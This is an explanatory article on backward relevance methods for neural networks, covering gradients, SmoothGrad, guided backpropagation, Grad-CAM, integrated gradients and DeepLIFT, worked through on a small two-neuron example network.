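# Backward relevance scores: attributing a neural network's prediction to pixels and tokens

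## What does a relevance score say about a single prediction?

An image classifier takes in the colour values of an image's pixels and outputs one number for each class on a fixed list, such as "shark" or "boat". It labels the image with the class that has the highest number. The output does not show which pixels led to it. Backward relevance methods try to recover that information with a second computation, which starts from the output, runs through the network in reverse and ends with a score for every pixel. The scores can be drawn as colours at the positions of their pixels to form a relevance map, also called a heatmap or saliency map.

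Bach, Samek and colleagues (2018) open their patent application, *Relevance Score Assignment for Artificial Neural Networks*, with the shark. They suggest that such a map could show a user that the label came mainly from the fin. Their example is a schematic figure, not an experiment. *Where do Models go Wrong?* (2021) uses a real photograph of a great white shark, which ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, labelled a killer whale. A map of that photograph, computed through the network's parameters, highlighted a seal and a boat. The researchers pasted the seal and the boat onto 40 other shark images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. The probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average. They suspect that the network had learned to associate a sea creature next to a man-made object with killer whales, because such objects often appear in the killer whale pictures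 of ImageNet, the image collection they used.

### What the network computes

A neural network consists of neurons, which are small units of arithmetic. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one by zero:

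ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The computation from input to output is called the forward pass. Training sets the weights and biases, and relevance methods are applied afterwards without changing them. In a classifier, the last layer has one neuron per class, and each neuron's raw value is the logit for its class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

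The gradient of a logit with respect to the input is a list with one number per input value. Each number is a partial derivative: the rate at which the logit changes when that value changes slightly and the others stay where they are. To get from the input to the logit one has to pass through the layers in between, and the chain rule of calculus covers this. One multiplies the derivatives along each route from the input value to the output and then adds up the routes. With a single layer of neurons h₁, h₂, … between the input x and the output f, this gives

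∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂f/∂hⱼ) · (∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ)

Backpropagation applies the chain rule one layer at a time, starting from the output. It computes the derivative of f with respect to each neuron once and reuses it for every path through that neuron. In training, backpropagation computes how an error measure changes with the weights. For a relevance map, the weights stay fixed and the computation continues to the pixels. Some methods replace the derivative with another quantity along the way, but they also work layer by layer from the output, and any such computation is called a backward pass.

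### One input and one output

An input portion is the unit that receives a score. In images it is usually a pixel or a square patch, and in text a token (a word or a piece of one). The patent application by Bach and colleagues also claims audio samples, video frames and the nodes of a graph such as a social network. A portion may cover several numbers, such as the red, green and blue values of a colour pixel. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) adds the scores of these three values to get one score for the pixel.

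Given an input x₁, …, x_N and a target score f, a method returns relevance scores R₁, …, R_N. The target score is the number someone has chosen to explain, usually the logit of one class, as in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). A network with a thousand classes therefore has a thousand possible sets of relevance scores for the same photograph. A seal in the photograph might score high for "killer whale" and below zero for "great white shark" without either map being wrong.

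The scores apply to one input and one chosen output, not to what the network responds to in sharks generally. The fin may score highly in one photograph but contribute nothing in another, taken from below, where no fin is in view. Montavon and colleagues treat the general question as a separate problem, which one can approach by searching for an artificial image that maximizes the "shark" output.

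A relevance score describes how an input affected the network's prediction, not how that input affects anything in the world. Suppose a bank's network rates applicants for credit by age, address and income, and the address gets a large negative score. This means the address lowered this applicant's rating, but it doesn't show that living there makes people default or that moving would make the applicant a better risk. Sarpong and Commey class attributions as associations relative to some reference. Interpreting them as causal effects requires assumptions about how the data arose, which Sarpong and Commey think are rarely stated and even more rarely true.

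### Three things a score may mean

Even for one input and one output, "relevance" is a loose word. At least three different quantities go by that name.

Sensitivity is how much the target score would change for a very small change in an input value. It is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, often squared or stripped of its sign. A contribution is a share of the target score itself, or of its change from a baseline, which is a reference input such as a black image. The shares of all the portions ought to add up to the whole. The effect of removal is the result of an experiment: set the portion to some neutral value, run the network again and see how far the target score falls. With zero as the neutral value, the effect is

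f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0)

Montavon and colleagues illustrate the difference between sensitivity and contribution with a network that detects cars. Sensitivity concerns the question "what makes this image more/less a car?", while contribution concerns the more basic question "what makes this image a car?" This is because the squared derivatives add up to the squared length of the gradient, so they divide up the steepness of f at the point x rather than the value of f.

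Sensitivity scores and contribution scores can highlight very different parts of the same picture. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) analysed a photograph of a scooter on an empty street and found large sensitivity on the bare street. Their explanation is that adding motorbike-like shapes there would raise the "scooter" score. This fact about the network may be useful, but it hardly explains why the network labelled this picture a scooter. Their contribution scores fell on the scooter-like structures.

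### The linear case

In a linear model the contributions need no special method. Such a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_Nx_N

A linear model's output is a sum with one term per input, so the natural contribution of input i is its own term, wᵢxᵢ. The sensitivity is wᵢ alone, which does not change from one prediction to the next. The product is zero when a feature is absent, even if its weight is large. Samek and colleagues justify using the product to explain a single prediction on the grounds that a feature should count as relevant if the model gives it weight and it is also present in the image.

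*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The weights show where the next dollar would add more, and they favor the second investment by nearly ten to one. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the predicted capital is $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first investment and $10,000 from the second. (The paper prints $1,000 for the latter, but its own total requires $10,000.) The first investment therefore ranks higher by contribution and the second by weight, and both rankings are correct. Setting x₁ to zero lowers C by exactly $105,000, so removal agrees with contribution here.

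The weights are misleading only if they are read as shares. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) gives a regression example where several variables act linearly on the output. The gradient gave each of them a score close to one for every prediction, regardless of the variable's effect on that prediction. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivities "local" and contributions "global" attributions, whereas most other writers, including Sarpong and Commey, use "local" for anything that concerns a single prediction.

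The standard interpretation of a contribution's sign comes from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They assume a classifier whose output is positive when it detects the object, negative when it does not, and zero when it is most uncertain. A pixel with R > 0 then contributes evidence that the object is present, and a pixel with R < 0 contributes evidence against it. A plain sensitivity cannot be read this way, because it describes how the score would respond to a hypothetical change in the pixel. A negative derivative means that the score would fall if the pixel's value rose.

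Relevance scores also need careful reading when there are many classes. A logit of zero is then no longer a dividing line, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A patch of grey skin may add to the "shark" logit but add even more to the "killer whale" logit, so it has a positive score for "shark" even though it makes that label less probable. The difference between the two logits is a better target score for explaining why the network preferred one class to the other.

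Relevance scores can add up to the output and still be wrong, as Bach and colleagues showed with a linear counterexample. If a model has two terms, 6 and −2, and no bias, its output is 4. Dividing the 4 in proportion to the absolute size of the terms gives scores of 3 and 1. These add up correctly, but the second score is positive even though the second input is evidence against the prediction. The terms themselves also add up to 4, and they keep the sign. When a model has a bias, Bach and colleagues give each input its own term plus an equal share of the bias. The equal split is a convention, since the bias belongs to no input in particular.

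### Why run the computation backward

Removal is the easiest of the three meanings to understand, and it needs no theory of how to divide a prediction among the inputs, but it is slow. A colour image of the common size 224 × 224 pixels contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so removing them one at a time takes 150,528 forward passes. If each pass takes a hundredth of a second, that is about 25 minutes for one image, though graphics processors can shorten this by running many passes in parallel. Ancona and colleagues mention a removal method that can take hours. A backward pass scores all 150,528 values together, because they share the intermediate results of the layers above them, and it takes only a small multiple of the time of a forward pass. Some methods need several backward passes, but the number does not grow with the number of input portions.

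Covering larger pieces of the image reduces the computation that removal needs. Squares of 16 × 16 pixels bring the number of removals down to 196. But the scores then depend on the size of the squares. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of an image with grey patches of several sizes, only the larger patches produced a map that centred on the main subject. Backward scores are faster to compute, but they are harder to interpret. A removal score is by definition an observed change in the output, while a backward score comes from a rule, and Ancona and colleagues concede that it is hard to tie such a score directly to any change in the output.

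### A network small enough to work by hand

The linear case is easy because the forward pass hands over the terms ready-made. A ReLU is enough to spoil this, and two of them make a network on which one can check every method with pencil and paper. It has two inputs, two neurons in the middle and one output, and no biases:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, 3·x₁ − x₂)

f = 2·h₁ − 2·h₂

Let the input be x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. The first neuron receives 1 from x₁ and 2 from x₂, so h₁ = 3. The second receives 3 from x₁ and −2 from x₂, so h₂ = 1. Both sums are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The target score is the output, f = 2·3 − 2·1 = 4.

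The last step is linear, so h₁ contributes 6 to f and h₂ contributes −2. The inputs' shares are less clear. The first input feeds h₁, which raises f, but it also feeds h₂, which lowers f, with three times the weight. The second input raises h₁ and lowers h₂. Both effects increase f, but the second stops once h₂ reaches zero, which happens at x₂ = 3 when x₁ = 1. When both inputs are zero, f is also zero, so the full 4 can be divided between them.

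A prediction of 4 could be split between x₁ and x₂ as 2 and 2, −4 and 8, or −2 and 6, since each pair adds up to 4.

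## What does the gradient of the output show about the input?

The gradient of the target score is the simplest thing a backward pass can compute, and many other methods either start from it or change one of its steps. In the small network, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the pass begins with a 1 at the output. The output weights turn this into a signal of 2 at h₁ and −2 at h₂. Both neurons are active, meaning that a positive sum entered their ReLUs, so the signals pass through unchanged. The weights of the first layer then carry them to the inputs:

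∂f/∂x₁ = 2·1 + (−2)·3 = −4

∂f/∂x₂ = 2·1 + (−2)·(−1) = 4

The gradient (−4, 4) describes how f responds to small changes in the input. Raising x₁ from 1 to 1.1 lowers f from 4 to 3.6, and raising x₂ from 2 to 2.1 increases f from 4 to 4.4.

### From a gradient to a map

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed using the gradient to explain single predictions. For a two-class classifier, their "explanation vector" is the gradient of the positive class's probability at the input being explained.

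They tried this on a statistical classifier that used counts of 142 molecular substructures to predict whether a compound causes mutations. Chemists already knew ten of these substructures to be harmful, and nine of the ten had positive derivatives across the 4,512 test compounds. Epoxides, one of the ten, had positive derivatives in almost all non-steroids but slightly negative ones in almost all steroids. A single ranking of substructures for the whole dataset would have hidden this difference, which matches the immunity of steroids to epoxides that chemists described in 1983.

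Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to deep image classifiers. They run the image forward, choose the logit S of one class and backpropagate from it to the pixels. This yields three derivatives per colour pixel, for red, green and blue, of which they keep the largest in absolute value:

M(pixel) = max over colours of |∂S/∂I(pixel, colour)|

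Their justification is that any smooth function is approximately linear near a given point. Near the image I₀, the logit is approximately wᵀI + b, where w is the gradient at I₀, and in a linear model the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. They use the logit instead of the class's probability because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. Taking the absolute value discards the direction of the effect, so in the small network both inputs would get a 4 and look equally bright, although increasing one lowers the score and increasing the other raises it.

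Simonyan and colleagues expected the sensitive pixels to lie on the object, and they entered a localisation contest on that basis. They used a colour segmentation program to grow a region from the most sensitive pixels, then drew a box around it. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network had learned only from image labels, not from marked positions. The maps therefore carry some information about where an object is, but this does not show that the sensitive pixels produced the score.

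### What would change the score, and what produced it

The gradient does not necessarily point toward the decision boundary, where the classifier changes its answer, so it may not show how to reverse the decision.

At some inputs to the small network, the gradient does not point toward the nearest place where the output changes sign. Suppose that f > 0 means "object present" and f < 0 means "object absent". At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4, the second neuron, h₂, is off, f is 10 and the gradient is (2, 2). Lowering both inputs equally therefore reduces f fastest. This brings f to zero at (−1.5, 1.5), but beyond that point both neurons are off and f stays at zero however far the inputs are lowered. The nearest point where f is about to turn negative is (2.5, 2.5), and the direction toward it is at a right angle to the gradient. A small step in that direction leaves f unchanged, because f starts to change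 only when h₂ switches on.

Baehrens and colleagues describe similar cases. In one, a support vector machine (a classifier that compares an input with stored examples) separates two clusters of points on a line. Its output falls to zero far from the data, so the derivative at the outer edges points the wrong way. In another, the input is in the middle of its class, where the probability peaks and the gradient is zero. Second derivatives can still identify the relevant feature there, but without a sign.

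The same problem affects photographs. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) examines the gradients of Inception, an image classifier from Google, on a picture that contains a camera. Most of the high-gradient pixels lay outside the camera, even after the researchers blackened parts of the picture to the left of the camera and above it and recomputed the gradient. A decisive feature can also have almost no gradient because the score has stopped responding to it. Methods with a baseline try to solve this saturation problem.

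### Noise, and averaging it away

Raw gradient maps of photographs tend to look like scattered dots, at best roughly concentrated on the object. A ReLU network is linear within regions of its input space, and its gradient jumps at the borders between regions, where a neuron switches on or off. A deep network has a vast number of these borders. In the small network, the gradient jumps from (−4, 4) to (2, 2) where h₂ switches off, so increasing x₁ lowers the score before the jump and raises it after.

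In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues measured how depth affects the gradient. They built networks with a single numerical input and 200 neurons per layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Derivatives at neighbouring inputs were similar when the network had one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the derivatives looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

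Their theorem explains this by counting routes through the network. For two typical inputs, half the neurons in a layer are active for each input, but only a quarter are active for both. Each additional layer therefore halves the share of one input's active routes that are also active for the other, and the correlation between the two gradients falls as 1/2ᴸ, where L is the number of layers. In residual networks, which add a layer's input back to its output, the correlation falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/√L with the usual normalization. For 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of about 0.1 in a residual network and practically zero in a network without these connections.

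These results concern networks with random starting weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the shattering to decrease during training. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give more direct evidence about a trained classifier in *SmoothGrad*. They moved an image along a line so short that a person could not tell the two ends apart, and the network classified every image along it correctly. Yet the derivatives for one pixel fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. This is only one pixel in one picture, but it helps explain dotted maps, since each dot may be correct for the exact image but wrong for a copy that looks identical.

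SmoothGrad replaces the gradient at one point by an average over the neighbourhood. One makes n copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, computes a gradient map M for every copy and takes the mean:

M̂(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ M(x + εₖ), with εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with σ at 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. If M keeps its signs, the mean approximates the gradient of the average score over all the noisy images around x.

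In the small network, noise with σ = 0.47 switches h₂ off in about a quarter of the noisy copies of (1, 2). The gradient is (−4, 4) when h₂ is on and (2, 2) when it is off, so the average over the copies is about (−2.5, 3.5). This average describes the neighbourhood of (1, 2), but it is wrong at (1, 2) itself, where the gradient is (−4, 4).

The original paper's evidence for SmoothGrad is visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and judged its maps more coherent than plain gradients, but they acknowledge that they had no ground truth for comparison. They also leave open whether the dots they removed were noise or pixels that the network used. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that pixel values have a fixed range and that the added noise pushes some of them outside it. A pure black pixel, for example, falls below the minimum value in half of the copies. The paper finds noise from these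 out-of-range images in almost every SmoothGrad map, with a share as high as 12.62%. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) discusses two related methods, NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the network's weights, and FusionGrad, which adds it to both the weights and the input.

### Multiplying by the input

Smoothing leaves the meaning of the score as it was, a sensitivity. To get from there to a contribution, the obvious step is to copy the linear case and multiply each derivative by the value of its input:

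Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

For the small network this gives 1·(−4) = −4 and 2·4 = 8. Read as contributions, these scores mean that x₁ lowered the prediction by 4 and x₂ raised it by 8. Unlike the entries of the plain gradient, they add up to the output, 4. This is because the network has no biases, so around this input it computes f = −4·x₁ + 4·x₂. In a network with biases, the local formula also has a constant term, and the sum of the scores differs from the output by that term.

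*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. Setting x₂ to zero takes f from 4 to −4, a fall of 8, which matches its score exactly. Setting x₁ to zero should raise f by 4, but f ends at 4, where it started. As x₁ falls from 1, f at first climbs as predicted, reaching 5⅓ at x₁ = 2/3, but then h₂ switches off and f comes back down. The estimate holds as long as no neuron switches on the way to zero, and in a deep network many will.

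On images, the product of gradient and input usually looks sharper than the gradient alone, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. An edge between black and white in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none. A pixel with the value zero always gets a score of zero, so if zero stands for black, the map of a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average training image from their network's inputs, so in that network, pixels that match the average get zero. The colour encoding therefore affects which parts of the image can count as relevant.

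### Other rules at the ReLU

Another group of methods leaves the inputs alone and changes the backward signal at each ReLU. Zeiler and Fergus developed the first, deconvolution, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to see which patterns in an image excite a given neuron. Simonyan and colleagues compared deconvolution with backpropagation layer by layer and found that the two differ only at the ReLUs. Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), combines their two ReLU rules.

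Let z be a ReLU's input in the forward pass, and G the signal that reaches the ReLU from above in the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation sets G to zero if z was negative. Deconvolution sets G to zero if G is negative, regardless of z. Guided backpropagation sets G to zero if either z or G is negative.

| z (forward) | G (backward) | Backpropagation | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
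| positive | positive | G | G | G |
| positive | negative | G | 0 | 0 |
| negative | positive | 0 | G | 0 |
| negative | negative | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the small network, the signal is 2 at h₁ and −2 at h₂. Guided backpropagation passes the first and blocks the second, so each input receives 2·1 and the result is (2, 2). This result includes only the inputs' effects through h₁. It omits the larger effect of x₁, which lowers f by increasing h₂. It also omits some support for the prediction, because x₂ raises f partly by reducing h₂. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) states that a pixel stands out only if some path leads from it to the output through active neurons alone, with a positive derivative at every step.

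The guided backpropagation scores, 2 and 2, add up to the output of 4 only by coincidence. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 4, the output doubles to 8 and gradient × input doubles to (−8, 16), but guided backpropagation still gives (2, 2).

Deconvolution also gives (2, 2), and does so for every input, since its rule does not depend on z. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −2, for instance, only h₂ is active and f is −10. The gradient there is (−6, 2) and guided backpropagation gives (0, 0), but deconvolution still gives (2, 2). In real networks, deconvolution's result depends on the image through max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch. Deconvolution records where that value was and sends the signal back to the same place. In a network that Springenberg and colleagues built without such layers, deconvolution produced no recognizable structure from the higher layers, while guided backpropagation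 gave sharp pictures.

Springenberg and colleagues note that neither method computes a true gradient, so the maps can't be read as showing how the output responds to small changes in the input. In the comparison by Smilkov and colleagues, guided backpropagation produced the sharpest maps but was the weakest at telling apart two objects in one picture, and it tended to fail on images with uniform backgrounds. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) notes that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image and fails sanity checks, such as tests with randomised weights.

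### Grad-CAM

If the maps for "cat" and "dog" look alike, neither explains its label well. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) reports that guided backpropagation produces similar maps for the two labels on a picture that shows both animals. The paper's method, Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping, stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. Its maps are less detailed, but they depend on the class.

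Image classifiers of this kind consist largely of convolutional layers. Each of these layers applies many small sets of weights at every position of its input, and the results from each set form a grid called a feature map, or channel. Each channel responds to its own pattern, and each cell of the grid corresponds to a place in the image. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer because its channels respond to the most complex patterns, such as parts of objects, while still preserving position.

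Grad-CAM first backpropagates from the logit y of the chosen class to the feature maps A¹, A², … of that layer. It averages the derivatives over all Z cells of a channel, which gives one weight per channel:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then multiplies every channel by its weight, adds the channels up cell by cell and replaces negative sums by zero:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ·Aᵏ)

The last step enlarges L to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which sets each pixel to a weighted average of the nearest cells.

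A cell scores highly if channels that raise the logit are strongly active there. The ReLU removes cells where the evidence against the class outweighs the evidence for it. Selvaraju and colleagues expect these cells to belong to other objects. Without the ReLU, their method mislocated the object in 74.98% of images, up from 59.65%. This supports using the ReLU to find objects, but the ReLU also makes the map a one-sided account of the prediction, because a region that counted against the label looks the same as one that played no part. A variant reverses the sign of the derivatives to show the regions whose removal would make the network more confident.

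The maps are coarse because the layer's grid is coarse. In VGG-16, a common classifier, the last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 cells, so in an image of 224 × 224 pixels each cell corresponds to a square of 16 × 16 pixels. The finished heatmap has smooth edges because of interpolation, which adds no information. Selvaraju and colleagues describe an image in which the method missed the bicycles, and they suspect that the bicycles were too thin for the grid. Earlier layers have finer grids but give worse maps, because their channels respond to local features such as edges.

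Averaging the derivatives over positions also loses detail. If a channel raises the logit in the left half of the image and lowers it equally in the right half, its weight is zero and it disappears from the map. The averaging loses nothing in the architecture required by Class Activation Mapping (CAM), the method that Grad-CAM generalizes. That network averages each channel over all positions and feeds the averages directly into a linear output layer, so the derivative is the same in every cell of a channel. Before the ReLU is applied, the cells of the map then add up to the logit, apart from any bias. Most classifiers have more layers between the channels and the output, and for them the channel weight is only an approximation.

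CAM needs a network of that form. Converting an existing network means retraining it, which raised VGG-16's classification error by about three percentage points. Grad-CAM leaves the network unchanged. It needs a layer whose outputs keep their positions in the image and a differentiable path from that layer to the target score, so the target doesn't have to be an image class. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a network that answers questions about pictures and asked what colour a fire hydrant was. The map covered the hydrant's red lower part for the answer "red" and its yellow cap for "yellow".

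Guided Grad-CAM recovers fine detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel. The Grad-CAM map determines which region is visible. Guided backpropagation supplies the lines and textures within that region, so these details have that method's weaknesses.

The small network has no grid, but we can treat h₁ and h₂ as two channels with one cell each. Their weights are 2 and −2 and their activations are 3 and 1, so the map is ReLU(2·3 − 2·1) = 4. The one cell covers both inputs and receives the entire prediction, so the map doesn't show how the prediction is divided between x₁ and x₂.

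## How can scores account for the change from a reference input?

A network can depend heavily on an input whose gradient is zero. Take a network with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output f(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, so gradient × input is also 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. The output is saturated at x = 2, meaning that small changes in x no longer affect it.

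Removing inputs one at a time can fail in the same way. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network with two inputs that computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). At (1, 1) its output is 1. Setting either input to zero leaves the output at 1, so both removal scores are zero, even though setting both inputs to zero lowers the output to 0.

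A baseline x′ avoids this problem. The scores divide the whole change f(x) − f(x′) among the inputs that differ between x′ and x, rather than describe how f behaves near x.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, collect gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. Their method, integrated gradients, moves along the straight line from x′ to x and averages each input's derivative over that line. It then multiplies the average by the distance the input has moved:

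IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. In the saturated example with baseline 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average derivative is ½ and x changes by 2, so the score is ½ × 2 = 1, the full change in f.

In practice a computer replaces the integral by a sum over m points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

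For the saturated example, 5 steps give 0.8 and 25 steps give 0.96. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5% of the exact value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. With a single step and a baseline of zero, the formula reduces to gradient × input.

Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, which means that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). To prove this, let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at each point of the line. By the chain rule,

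g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the right side into the sum of the scores. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes g(1) − g(0), which equals f(x) − f(x′). A ReLU network has no derivative where a neuron switches on or off, but its output is continuous, and the isolated points where the line crosses such a border add nothing to the integral.

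Completeness also gives an easy check on the approximation. If the scores don't add up to f(x) − f(x′), m is too small. When the output at the baseline is close to zero, the scores add up to roughly the prediction itself. Sundararajan and colleagues use this for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms together contributed 46% of the prediction score, and all other pairs together contributed −3%.

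### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment that distinguishes a bad map from a badly behaved model, or from the effects of feeding the network unnatural images. So they argued from axioms, properties that any method should have.

The sensitivity axiom requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and have different predictions, that feature gets a nonzero score. The plain derivative, which is also called sensitivity, violates this axiom, as the saturated example shows. A complete method always satisfies it, because it must assign the whole change in the prediction to the one feature that differs.

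Implementation invariance requires two networks that give the same output for every input to receive the same scores, even if they compute that output differently. Gradients meet this condition because they depend only on the function from input to output, and integrated gradients meet it because they are built from gradients.

Gradient × input is also implementation-invariant, but it lacks sensitivity and generally lacks completeness. Sarpong and Commey state that it is complete only if f is linear. That is slightly too strict, because it is also complete for any ReLU network without biases, including the small network. Scaling the input of such a network by a positive factor scales each neuron's input sum by the same factor, so no neuron turns on or off along the path from zero to the input. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline therefore gives the same scores as gradient × input.

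These axioms allow paths other than a straight line. Any smooth path from x′ to x yields scores with the same total, though it may divide that total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives two inputs equal scores when swapping them never changes f and they have equal values in both x and x′. Economists had already used the same formula, under the name Aumann–Shapley, to divide the cost of a project among its participants. Sarpong and Commey point out that each such uniqueness result applies only within a class of methods fixed in advance. A later impossibility theorem also limits what complete and linear methods can predict about a changed input, so satisfying the axioms does not guarantee useful scores.

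### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, also divides the change from a baseline, called the reference, but it needs only one backward pass. It runs both the reference and the actual input through the network, then subtracts each neuron's activation on the reference from its activation on the actual input to get Δ. The contributions C to a neuron t must add up to Δt, so the scores at the input add up to f(x) − f(x′).

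The backward pass carries multipliers, which play the part of derivatives. The multiplier from x to t is the contribution of x divided by its own change:

m(x→t) = C(x→t) / Δx

Multipliers follow a chain rule. If x influences z through neurons y₁, y₂, …, then

m(x→z) = Σⱼ m(x→yⱼ) · m(yⱼ→z)

In a linear layer, the multiplier is the weight. At a ReLU, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule divides the change in the output by the change in the input. When the input change is near zero, it uses the derivative instead, to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

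For the small network at (1, 2), take the reference (−1, 1). The sums entering the two ReLUs are 0 and −4 at the reference, so h₁, h₂ and f are all zero there. At (1, 2) the sums are 3 and 1. The sum at h₁ has therefore risen by 3 and its output by 3, which gives a multiplier of 1. The sum at h₂ has risen by 5 but its output by only 1, so its multiplier is 0.2. The chain rule gives

m(x₁→f) = 2·1·1 + (−2)·0.2·3 = 0.8

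m(x₂→f) = 2·1·1 + (−2)·0.2·(−1) = 2.4

Since x₁ has changed by 2 and x₂ by 1, their scores are 1.6 and 2.4, which add up to 4. Integrated gradients give the same scores, because the average slope of a ReLU along the line is the change in its output divided by the change in its input. In deeper networks the two methods can give different scores, because integrated gradients multiply the slopes along each route through the network and then average the products over the line, whereas DeepLIFT multiplies the average slopes.

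This shortcut costs DeepLIFT its implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues give a counterexample with two networks:

f = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

g = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

The two inner expressions differ only when x₁ < 1, where both outputs are zero, so f and g agree everywhere. At (3, 1), both output 1. With (0, 0) as the reference, the Rescale rule assigns 1.5 and −0.5 to the inputs of f but 2 and −1 to those of g, while integrated gradients assign 1.5 and −0.5 for both functions. This example contradicts Sarpong and Commey, who list DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule as implementation-invariant.

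How much violating the axiom matters depends on what one wants to explain. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defends the axiom by arguing that scores could otherwise carry information about the architecture. That information is unwanted in an explanation of the function, but it is less obviously a fault when the aim is to explain how this particular network arrives at its answer.

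### Inputs that work together

When two inputs matter only in combination, neither method offers an obvious way to divide the change between them. Suppose a network computes min(x₁, x₂), the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). Because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input, integrated gradients assign it the whole change of 1 and give x₂ nothing. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule does the same. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading, since the output would be zero if x₂ stayed at its baseline value.

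They address this with a second rule for nonlinear neurons, RevealCancel, which treats the positive and negative parts of a neuron's input separately. It measures the effect of the positive part twice, once before adding the negative part and once after, and takes the average. It does the same for the negative part. For the minimum, this assigns ½ to each input.

The averaging in RevealCancel comes from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. To compute Shapley values here, one starts at the baseline, switches the inputs to their actual values one by one, and averages the change in f from each input over all orders. The small network has only two orders. Starting from (0, 0), switching x₁ first takes f from 0 to −4, and then switching x₂ takes it to 4. In the other order, switching x₂ takes f from 0 to 4, and switching x₁ changes nothing. The averages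 are −2 for x₁ and 6 for x₂, the same as RevealCancel's scores. Integrated gradients give −4 and 8 from the same baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result for the minimum. They also object to the amount of computation Shapley values require, since an image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000! possible orders and even a single order takes 10,000 forward passes. Halfway through an order, the image mixes input and baseline and may not resemble anything in the training data.

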